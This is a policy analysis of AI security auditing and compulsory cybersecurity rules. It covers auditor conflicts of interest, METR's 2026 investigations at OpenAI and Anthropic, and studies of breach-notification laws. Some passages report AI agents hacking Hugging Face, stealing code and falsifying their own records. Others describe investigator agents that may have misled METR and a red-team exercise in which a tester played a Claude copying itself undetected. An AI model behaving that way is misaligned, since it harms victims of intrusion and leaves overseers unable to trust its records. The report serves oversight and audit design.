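An AI auditor hired by the developer it audits would have almost the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors had. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Gujarat certified its auditors, rotated them and could strike them off, yet most violations still went unreported. A law that required AI developers to hire a certified auditor of their own choice would closely resemble Gujarat's old system.

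The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI audits. A second team can measure a chimney again the following week with a standard instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. For AI monitors, no one has agreed on how many missed attacks are acceptable, and the developer may have changed the model before the second test. The result also depends on the team's skill, as with any adaptive attack. If two AI auditors disagreed, a regulator could not easily tell whether one was dishonest or less skilled.

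A regulator could avoid this problem by planting something for the auditor to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which the person paying for the information secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the regulator could stage a harmless intrusion, leave traces of it in the logs, and base part of the auditor's pay on how many of those traces it finds. The share found would give a detection rate for each auditor.

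Random assignment needs a pool of auditors, and Gujarat's had 42 firms in the first year. It also wastes effort if each new auditor has to spend weeks learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex clients for more than one year.

We can't learn about access from the experiment, because a pollution auditor can measure the smoke directly, whereas an AI auditor mostly sees what the company provides. Two investigations in 2026 show how much difference that makes.

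### Six days at OpenAI

After the July intrusion, two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the records that METR read were made.) The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the design of the hacking test contributed to the agents' behaviour. They left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would help. The investigation therefore covered what the agents did and why, but not the questions with which an audit of detection would have begun.

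The plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' runs and then about 200 more, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR traced a sample of the agents' messages back to their authors and suspected that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found the transcripts covered only about 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search that METR could verify, and coverage rose to just over 90%.

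METR learned only on that third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which a report based on the original two days would have missed. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, particularly as METR had offered to publish with the gaps described. But OpenAI didn't have to invite them back, and a less willing company could have stopped at 30%.

METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it could not run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI says its own researchers could not use either. There was far too much text for METR's three reviewers to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that these agents misled it.

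OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained. METR states that OpenAI cut nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

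Refusing a fee removes only part of an auditor's incentive to be lenient. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to be lenient, since they wanted the plant to hire them again.

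A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US board that investigates air crashes, and wants the law to require this if companies refuse. According to The Decoder, METR's list of what a thorough investigation needs includes running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Of these, OpenAI gave METR the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts.

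### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It studied how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, so the findings do not bear directly on attacks. The terms of the study are still relevant, because an audit of security controls could easily use the same terms.

Access to unpublished material improved METR's findings. Anthropic shared data on models it had not released, including three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, with those models included, METR estimated that capabilities were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, compared with Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 for an earlier set of models. METR also compared the public and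 private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which an outsider with only published documents could not have done. It found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A German translation of METR's statement, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It concedes that the public still has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

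The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion. Outside experts might have helped settle the question if they could have read the evidence.

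Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR is worried about. Both reasons are plausible and would justify the same cuts, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the redaction was for safety and how much was for business.

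His argument is about publication and is a much weaker reason to keep evidence from the auditor. McCandlish himself says that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. Leaks are the more serious objection, since an auditor who knows several rival developers' secrets is an obvious target for spies and hackers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A law could also require that the full report go to a regulator bound to secrecy and that a shorter version be published. Financial supervisors already handle the results of threat-led tests similarly.

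METR has shown that an invited, unpaid auditor can be critical. In May 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. But the review depended on an invitation, and a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to invite a reviewer. The companies that outsiders examine may therefore be the ones with the least to hide.

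An earlier project came closer to an audit of detection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the pilot, a tester spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a malicious Claude that was trying to set up an unauthorised copy of an AI system without getting caught, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A mandate meant to raise detection should require this kind of audit, because an auditor who only reads policies and interviews managers will not learn whether anyone would notice an attack.

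### The Accord and the case for accreditation

The White House Accord makes an external auditor one of its four layers of control but lets the company choose the auditor. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

| Audit | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who is known to receive the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
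| Gujarat, reformed | Random draw | Common pool | The plant and the regulator |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee, free use of models | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee | Anthropic |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also objects that the Accord sets no standards for auditors and does not say what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that a favourable report means little. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work starts, published methods, independent review of the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai also wants reports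 to state what the auditor left out.

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and says so in the article. Stricter accreditation would bring Schellman customers and keep out some competitors. Desai's criticisms are still sound, and the example of a narrow scope fits what happened at OpenAI. But the proposals still let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, and Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications and disclosure will not be enough as long as it does.

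The Accord's six signatories could copy the Gujarat reform without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let a neutral body assign the auditors and repeat some of their tests. As with other voluntary schemes, a company that disliked its auditor could leave. Honest audits would also need to carry consequences, since Gujarat's milder offenders changed little, and the Accord has no penalties.

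### Whether there are enough auditors

No public count of qualified AI auditors seems to exist, so whether there are enough depends on how many organisations a mandate would cover. A team that needed 11 weeks per developer, as METR did at Anthropic, could complete four assessments a year, so two such teams could cover all six signatories annually. Staffing is therefore manageable for a law that applies only to the largest developers, although hiring auditors by 31 December leaves the signatories little time to choose carefully.

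A mandate for critical systems would require far more auditing. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 hospitals, banks and utilities in a country use AI in critical systems, and that each needs three auditors for four weeks a year. That is 12,000 weeks of work, or about 260 full-time auditors who understand both AI attacks and the systems they are inspecting. METR, working on a much smaller scale, said in an older post, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, that its future as an auditor depended partly on finding enough talent without neglecting its research.

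Better pay would attract some people to auditing. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it could use, probably because the fee covered the cost of the work. But AI security testers need more than a few months to gain experience, however well they are paid, and Desai warns that very expensive audits would shut out smaller developers. A regulator could require audits for only the riskiest systems at first, then extend the requirement to others as more auditors become available.

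AI can do part of an audit. METR says its investigation at OpenAI would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. But the agents also made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. One overlooked a large amount of data, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. Auditors who rely on such tools need time to check their output, and they cut that time first when clients shop for the lowest price. Regulators can at least watch whether the usual fee for an AI audit falls below the cost of running the tests, as audit fees did in Gujarat. If it does, some auditors are probably not running them.

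## What happened to breaches when security rules became compulsory

A single law usually requires firms to carry out monitoring, tests and audits together. Researchers have studied the effects of several such laws in America and Europe. Most of the studies compare data breaches (thefts or losses of personal data) before and after a rule took effect, or between organisations the rule covers and those it doesn't. This is the closest available evidence on strict and light-touch regimes, but it concerns ordinary attacks on hospitals, banks and other organisations, and the findings conflict.

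### Why a fall in reported breaches is hard to interpret

Most of these studies count recorded breaches. Any count of incidents depends on detection and reporting, as *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) notes. The invented figures below show how this can distort a comparison of the years before and after a law. In every row, firms report 75% of the breaches they notice.

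| | Breaches | Share noticed | Breaches reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 100 | 40% | 30 |
| Law prevents half of all breaches | 50 | 40% | 15 |
| Law leads firms to look less | 100 | 20% | 15 |
| Law prevents half and doubles detection | 50 | 80% | 30 |

The number of reported breaches could halve because the law prevents half of all breaches or because it discourages firms from looking for them. In the best case, the law both prevents breaches and improves detection, but these effects can cancel out and leave the number of reports unchanged. A study that finds no change in reports may therefore have missed a large effect.

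A law's content suggests which error is more likely. A fall in the breach count is fairly good evidence that fewer breaches happened if the law makes firms monitor and report more, since that should push the count up. The evidence is weaker if the law punishes firms for breaches without making them monitor, because they then have a reason not to look for them.

Late reporting can also make breaches appear to fall when they haven't. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* reports that California regulators had heard of 65% of the larger breaches from early 2012 within two quarters, but took three quarters to hear of the same share from late 2021. A researcher who counts too soon will miss a larger share of recent breaches than of old ones. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that disclosure laws have changed which breaches firms announce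 and how quickly, so figures from before and after such a law are not directly comparable.

### New York's rules for financial firms

The clearest result in favour of compulsory rules comes from New York. The state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, insurers and mortgage brokers, introduced cybersecurity rules on 1 March 2017 and gave firms two years to phase them in. The rules set specific security requirements and require firms to report breaches, according to *New York State Expected to Increase Enforcement of Cybersecurity Practices* (Dissent, 2020).

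Grindal's *What Work?*, a 2021 doctoral dissertation, examined New York's rules and three other American interventions: a Massachusetts data security law, the federal HITECH Act on health records, and the Federal Trade Commission's case against Wyndham Hotels. Grindal collected the breach reports that firms had to file with states and used segmented regression, which fits a trend to the reports before a rule and checks whether later reports depart from it. New York's rules were followed by about 27 fewer reported breaches in the next year. The other three interventions had no visible effect.

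If anything, New York's reporting duty should have raised the number of reports, so the fall is more convincing than it would be under a law that only punished breaches. But this method mainly compares a series with its own past, so another change affecting New York's financial firms in 2017 could explain the fall. Grindal also tested four interventions. If none had worked, and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success would still have been about 19%.

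Grindal does not expect the New York result to hold everywhere, and suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain why only one of the four appeared to work. Researchers could check this elsewhere, because a model law for American insurers closely resembles New York's rules. New York also tightened its rules in November 2023, which allows a second test. According to *NYDFS Updates Its Cybersecurity Regulation to Protect Against Growing Cyber Threats* (Dissent, 2023), firms now have to control access to their systems more tightly and assess their risks more regularly. If the original rules caused the fall, breaches should have fallen again after 2023, at least among firms not already doing these things.

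The federal Safeguards rules, which require US financial firms to protect customers' data, also seem to have helped. In *A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules*, Dinerman (2024) compared publicly traded financial companies with companies in other sectors, using data from 2005 to 2020. Dinerman found statistically significant differences in the likelihood and severity of successful breaches, and concludes that regulation can work in this sector.

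The main weakness is that the data include no years from before the rules, which took effect in 2001 for the banking regulators' version and 2003 for the Federal Trade Commission's. Banks have fought fraud for much longer than most companies and can afford larger security teams, so their breach record might have differed from other companies' even without the rules.

The financial results apply best to AI attacks on institutions that already have an experienced supervisor. New York's department knew its banks and insurers before it wrote the rules. Australia's planned regulator for frontier AI would have to learn about the developers while enforcing the law, so a similar effect could take longer to appear.

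### Whether breach notification laws prevent breaches

The first American law requiring firms to tell customers about a data breach took effect in California in 2003. By 2018 every other state had passed one. These laws do not require firms to monitor anything. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), they are supposed to make firms spend more on security because firms fear that disclosing a breach would hurt their reputation and sales and could lead to lawsuits.

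Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no sign that breach notification laws reduce breaches. They counted breaches in the 50 states and the District of Columbia for each year from 2005 to 2019 (765 observations). States passed their laws in different years, so Vaaler and Greenwood used difference-in-differences to compare the change in a state that had just passed a law with the change in other states over the same period. Neither the number of breaches nor the number of stolen or lost records changed significantly, even where the law let affected residents sue.

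Vaaler and Greenwood's figures leave room for fairly large effects, although they describe the results as precisely estimated. They estimate that the number of breaches fell by about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 24% fall to a 21% rise, which is compatible with a law preventing a fifth of all breaches. The estimate for records is much less precise. They treat any effect smaller than 36% of a standard deviation as negligible, and the number of records varies so much between states and years that even an 80% fall would count as negligible.

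Their data also make an effect harder to find:

- The breach database begins in 2005, two years after California's law took effect and in the same year as the laws of 11 other states.
- Fourteen states began to publish breach reports during the period, some when their laws took effect, so the database could collect more breaches there even if no more had happened.
- A notification law applies according to where the customers live. A company in Alabama, which had no law of its own until 2018, already had to notify its Californian customers.

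Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis on parts of the data that should be less affected by these problems and got similar results. But cases like the Alabama company's are hard to correct for. If firms in states without a law were already improving their security because of California's law, a comparison between states would show little difference even if the laws worked well.

Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, studied the same laws and reached the opposite conclusion. They also used the laws' different starting dates, but followed individual firms instead of adding up breaches by state. Firms had significantly fewer breaches after a law took effect, both from outside attacks and from internal causes. The reduction was larger at firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data.

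Kim and colleagues only have data on breaches that somebody detected and disclosed, so part of the reduction could come from firms looking less hard for breaches. Their best evidence against this is that firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Firms that only wanted to avoid bad news would have had less reason to do either.

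The two studies may be compatible. The state totals include public bodies and small firms, while the companies that disclose control weaknesses are mostly listed, so Kim and colleagues probably studied larger businesses. Their result could also lie within Vaaler and Greenwood's confidence interval. Notification laws seem to have made some firms improve their security, but the evidence does not show a large reduction in breaches nationally.

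These laws have a more basic gap for AI attacks, because they apply only to personal data. The theft of private code, such as the code the OpenAI agents took from Hugging Face, would not normally trigger them. Neither would an attack that shut down a power station without stealing anything. A notification duty for AI attacks would have to define a reportable event by what the attacker or agent did, not by the kind of data lost.

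### Measures that do not rely on victims' reports

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring something other than reported breaches. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured how promptly companies updated the software that runs their websites. A web server usually sends its software version to every visitor, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had saved this information. This gave Murciano-Goroff monthly records for 213,810 American companies between 2000 and 2018. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach.

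After California passed its notification law, companies based there used server software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. The average gain was about ten days, and companies with the most popular websites gained about a month. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest, though the comparison probably understates it because companies elsewhere with Californian customers also had to obey the law. The result concerns only prevention, since newer server software keeps out some intruders but doesn't help staff notice the others.

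Breaches can also be measured by the stolen data that criminals trade online. In *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, Frailey (2024) studied packages of this data traded between January 2017 and November 2023, comparing countries covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, with countries outside it. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data and report breaches, and allows large fines. After it took effect in 2018, the number of traded breaches from covered countries fell by about 60% relative to the others.

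The number of stolen records, however, did not fall measurably, because the average package grew by nearly 70% in the long run. Frailey explains this with a simple model in which a thief attacks only if the data are worth more than the attack costs. The GDPR made organisations hold less data and protect it better, so thieves found many small targets no longer worth attacking and concentrated on larger ones. A British government survey fits this explanation. Organisations with fewer than 50 employees made up 95% of reported breaches in the 2017 survey but only 48% in the 2022 survey.

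This evidence is useful because the packages include breaches that the victims may never have noticed, so firms could not have caused the fall by looking less hard for them. But the packages leave out data that thieves keep for themselves. Also, one study that Frailey cites found that European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones after the GDPR. Some of the fall may therefore have happened because there was less data to steal, which is unrelated to detection.

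The method can also exaggerate the benefit if thieves move elsewhere. Suppose they steal 100 packages from covered countries and 100 from the rest, then shift 20 of their thefts from the first group to the second. The total is still 200, but covered countries now lose 80 and the others 120, so covered countries appear to have one-third fewer breaches than they would have had without the rules.

If Frailey's model is right, attacks carried out with AI could reverse some of the gain. Automation lowers the cost of each attack, which would make small hospitals and firms worth attacking again. A rule that covered only the largest organisations would then miss many of the new targets.

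*Cybersecurity* (2025), by France's data protection authority, CNIL, estimates that the GDPR has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU. The estimate assumes that breach notification reduces identity theft by 2.5% to 6.1%, a range CNIL took from earlier economic studies. The 6.1% figure matches the result of a 2011 study of American state laws. Vaaler and Greenwood also found less identity theft in the early years of those laws, but no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. If the effect faded in Europe too, the estimate is too high for this type of crime. CNIL did not try to value the law's effect on ransomware and other attacks, so the total benefit could still be larger.

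Time to detection would answer the question more directly than any of these measures. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) recorded it for a small group of organisations before and after they introduced new sets of security controls. The median time to detect and respond to an incident fell from 19 hours to 14. One financial organisation barely improved because it had not enlarged its security operations team or changed its rules for linking alerts.

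No law required these changes, and the study had no comparison group, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of compulsory rules. The exception is more informative because it suggests that an organisation should not expect added controls to speed up its reactions if the people and software handling its alerts stay the same. A rule that demands only controls could have the same result. The study recorded times in hours, far below the average of more than 200 days that an IBM survey gave for data breaches in 2024. Such averages depend heavily on which incidents they include, and firms can misstate when they discovered a breach.

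### Voluntary and compulsory security in hospitals

Some of the best evidence for leaving security to the organisation comes from American hospitals. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) asked whether it matters when and why a hospital invests in security. Proactive investments are made before a breach and reactive ones after it. The sample covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, and Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* dates the data to 2005–2009.

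Kwon and Johnson used a hazard model to estimate how each factor changes the rate of security failures at hospitals. Proactive investment was associated with a lower failure rate, while reactive investment made no measurable difference. The benefit of proactive investment was smaller where hospitals faced legal pressure, so they conclude that voluntary investments achieve more than forced ones.

According to an appendix to the article, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower without legal pressure, but less than 1% lower with it.

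One result in the same appendix favours compulsion. For a hospital with no security investment, legal pressure was associated with a failure rate about 79% lower, an advantage that shrinks as investment rises. The law may have made neglectful hospitals adopt basic protections, leaving less for later investment to improve. If so, the finding that voluntary investment does more applies to additional spending and does not show that hospitals would have been safer without the law. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* reports that Johnson and Kwon hold a similar view, that compliance helps the worst hospitals but those that keep an up-to-date security plan get far more from their investments.

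The study cannot establish that either kind of investment caused the difference, because hospitals that invest before anything has gone wrong are probably better managed in other ways too. It again counts only the failures that hospitals detected and disclosed, so the very large estimated effect of legal pressure should not be taken literally.

One reason forced investment might achieve less is symbolic compliance, where an organisation adopts a practice to look responsible but does not make it part of its work. Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, compare it to a house with a burglar alarm sticker and no alarm. For example, a hospital might buy monitoring software without connecting it to its other systems or training anyone to use it.

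Angst and colleagues' 2017 article covers more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time, drawing also on characteristics such as size and ownership. Hospitals in the group they label symbolic were more often small, old, for-profit, faith-based or part of a small hospital chain, and less often academic. Security investments reduced breaches only in the other group, and only after some time.

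Nobody visited the hospitals to check whether they used what they had bought. The label "symbolic" is a plausible interpretation of a statistical pattern. Breach records helped define the symbolic group, so some difference between the groups was to be expected. A small hospital in that group may be short of money rather than insincere. If so, a heavier penalty would not help it much, but funding or a shared monitoring service might.

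Differences in detection could also distort the comparison. In Kwon and Johnson's data, academic hospitals had more than twice the failure rate of others, and larger hospitals also had more failures, even though Angst and colleagues would expect both to take security more seriously. These hospitals may attract more attacks or notice more of the attacks they receive.

Symbolic compliance is a serious risk for AI rules, because logs and monitoring software are easy to show an inspector. A hospital could store every action of its AI assistant for the required 180 days and never assign anyone to read the alerts. An inspector could check for this by choosing a few old alerts at random and asking who read them, when, and what they did next. A staged attack would be a better test but cost more.

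Certification is neither fully compulsory nor fully voluntary. Under a federal scheme to promote electronic health records, hospitals could attest that they met a set of standards, including some on data protection. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in the two groups.

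| Type of breach | Soon after attesting | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External attack | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accident by staff | More | Fewer |
| Deliberate act by staff | No link found | No link found |

The early rise in accidental breaches may reflect better detection. A hospital that starts to track who opens which record will discover mistakes that nobody noticed before, and can then prevent them. Or staff may have made more mistakes while learning a new system. A regulator that judged the scheme after one year would have seen more accidental breaches and might have abandoned it too early.

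These opposite changes may also help explain why Grindal found no effect from the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. If external breaches fall while accidental ones rise, the total may hardly change. A study of AI rules should therefore keep separate counts of prompt injections, attacks carried out with AI, and intrusions by AI agents that nobody ordered.

The external benefit did not grow after the first year, perhaps because hospitals stopped improving once they met the standard. Matching cannot remove every difference between hospitals that chose to attest and those that did not. Still, the result suggests that a single certificate is a poor basis for AI security, particularly when the certified model may change within months.

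### Fixed duties combined with a firm's own plans

Besides detailed rules and free choice, a third option is a law that requires firms to assess their risks and write their own security plans, and punishes those that don't. American health and financial firms have worked under such laws since the early 2000s. Thaw (2013), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, argues that this approach works best when combined with a fixed duty such as breach notification.

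Thaw analysed 2,107 breaches at American organisations between 2000 and 2010. Of these, 810 were at health and financial organisations, which already had to write security plans when notification laws arrived. The other 1,297 were in sectors without such a duty. Reports in both groups rose until about mid-2008, as firms learned that they had to notify, and then declined. The decline was almost four times as steep in the sectors without earlier rules.

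Thaw interprets this as support for the earlier rules, although it appears to count against them. If there is a limit to how many breaches a firm can prevent, a firm that already has good security has less room to improve, so its breaches will fall more slowly. On this reasoning, Thaw estimates that the combination may be up to four times as effective as notification alone.

The reasoning is too weak to support that number, because breaches would also decline slowly if the security plans had achieved nothing and health and financial firms were slow to respond to the new laws. A better comparison would use the number of breaches per firm, adjusted for how often attackers target each sector. The decline among health and financial firms was also not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so it is not clear that they improved at all after 2008. Thaw acknowledges that the size of the difference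 depends on the date chosen for the start of the decline.

Thaw's interviews with chief information security officers are more persuasive about how the two kinds of rule work together. Most notification laws exempt data that a firm has encrypted. One officer complained about other parts of these laws but said the exemption let firms comply simply by encrypting every portable device. Another said a well-known enforcement case helped justify security practices the company might otherwise have overlooked. Neither account measures an effect on breaches, but both suggest that a clear legal demand gives security staff an argument management will accept.

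The exemption also shows how firms concentrate on whatever a rule rewards. A firm need not report the theft of an encrypted laptop, so reported breaches can fall even if firms lose as many laptops as before. Frailey cites research by Miller and Tucker that found more reports of data loss where hospitals used encryption. Encryption protects data on a stolen laptop, but it does not stop an employee with a valid password from copying the data, and it would not stop an AI assistant that has permission to read them.

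The American rules for health data combine fixed requirements with room for choice. Each organisation must assess its own risks and choose measures suited to its size, systems and budget. But some measures are compulsory for everyone, such as giving each user a unique name or number so that the organisation can trace who did what. Organisations have more freedom over others, such as automatic logoff and encryption.

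AI rules could follow the same pattern. They could require every agent to act under its own identity, every log to be out of the agent's reach, and every serious alert to go to a named person with the power to stop the agent. The operator could choose the detection software.

### Comparisons of AI governance between countries

Studies that compare AI governance in different countries have so far mostly compared the content of the rules, though they could in principle fill the gap left by the older evidence. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) draws on laws, academic literature, industry papers and interviews to assess the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China on five criteria: risk mitigation, breadth, adaptability, transparency and accountability, and the involvement of outside groups. None of these criteria is a detection rate or a count of attacks.

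Al-Maamari concludes that the EU has the most structured system, that American rules encourage innovation but may be enforced unevenly, that the British approach is flexible but may leave gaps, and that China can act quickly but limits outside scrutiny. These descriptions of the four legal approaches are reasonable, but they don't show whether a hospital in Paris is more likely than one in Chicago to notice that someone has hijacked its AI assistant.

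*Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) lists the legal duties that would apply in the EU, the United States and China to three uses of AI: a robotic arm for rehabilitation, debt collection through a digital currency, and the allocation of scarce computing power. It compares what triggers each duty, what the operator must do and who enforces it. It rates enforcement as strong in the EU and China and moderate in the United States.

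The European rating can only describe the law as written, because the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems had not yet applied. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the gap between formal rules and enforcement and say their information on Chinese enforcement comes from secondary sources. Rating India would raise a similar problem, because CERT-In's guidelines would score well as written but may not bind the organisations that use AI.

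Even researchers who did measure detection would have trouble sorting AI systems into regulated and unregulated groups. Al-Maamari cites a review of more than 100 systems by the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation. The reviewers classed 18% as high-risk under the EU's rules and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%. Leaving out the unclear cases would remove two-fifths of the sample, while guessing would put some regulated systems in the unregulated group and make any real difference in detection look smaller than it was.

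## Incident reports under legal deadlines and under promises of protection

Reporting an attack doesn't raise an organisation's own detection rate, because it has already noticed the attack, but the report helps others who face the same one. Strict regimes use deadlines and fines to try to obtain reports, while aviation authorities have obtained many by promising not to punish the people who send them.

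### How one report helps the next target

A useful report includes details that other defenders can look for, such as an internet address the attacker used or an unusual sequence of commands. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) quotes Chris Butera of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". In November 2026, CISA added a standard vocabulary of attack techniques to its reporting form so that its analysts can tell when two reports describe the same campaign. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a water utility whose control system starts contacting systems outside its network. The cause could be a badly configured device, but an attack becomes much more likely if a second utility reports the same thing that week.

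The value of a report depends on how fast the warning travels. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker uses one method on 20 hospitals, one each day. A hospital has a 10% chance of noticing the attack unaided and a 60% chance once it has had a warning. If every hospital that notices sends a report, and the warning takes L days to reach the others, then for any day n later than L:

chance that the hospital attacked on day n has had no warning = 0.9ⁿ⁻ᴸ

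The table gives the average detection rate across the 20 hospitals.

| Time until the warning arrives | Every hospital that notices reports | Only half of them report |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10% | 10% |
| 1 day | 38% | 28% |
| 4 days | 32% | 23% |
| 16 days | 12% | 11% |

In this example, a warning keeps most of its benefit if hospitals report within 72 hours and the agency takes another day to send it out, but loses nearly all of it under a 15-day deadline. Getting every report after four days is also better than getting half of them after one, so a tight deadline does harm if it leads enough hospitals not to report.

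An attacker with AI agents could reach all 20 hospitals in one afternoon. Even reports filed within India's six-hour limit would then come too late for most of them, and would help only against the next campaign. Warnings about prompt injection also lose value quickly, because the attacker can reword the planted instruction. A report should therefore describe how the instruction reached the AI system as well as its wording. When an agent breaks into a system without orders, the report is most useful to the developer, who can switch the agent off.

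### Why organisations stay silent

An organisation that reports an incident may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers, while the warning benefits other organisations. Lin and She (2025) point out in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* that a report can also attract more attackers by exposing a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

An organisation that wants to stay silent about an incident seldom has to break the law openly. Current rules leave it room to decide that the event was not serious enough to report, or that it did not really know about the event until later.

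### The European Union's two reporting duties

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One, Article 55, is already in force and requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

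Article 73 gives providers of high-risk AI systems two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Only the two-day limit is short enough to help much against attacks that spread from one target to the next.

It is unclear whether Article 73 already applies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment that delayed the high-risk rules, postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, concludes that providers of AI in certain regulated products have had to report since 2 August 2026.

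A provider could reasonably disagree and argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. Even on the tracker's reading, the amendment did postpone Article 26, which requires a hospital or grid operator to tell the provider about a serious incident. The provider may therefore have to report an attack that nobody is required to tell it about.

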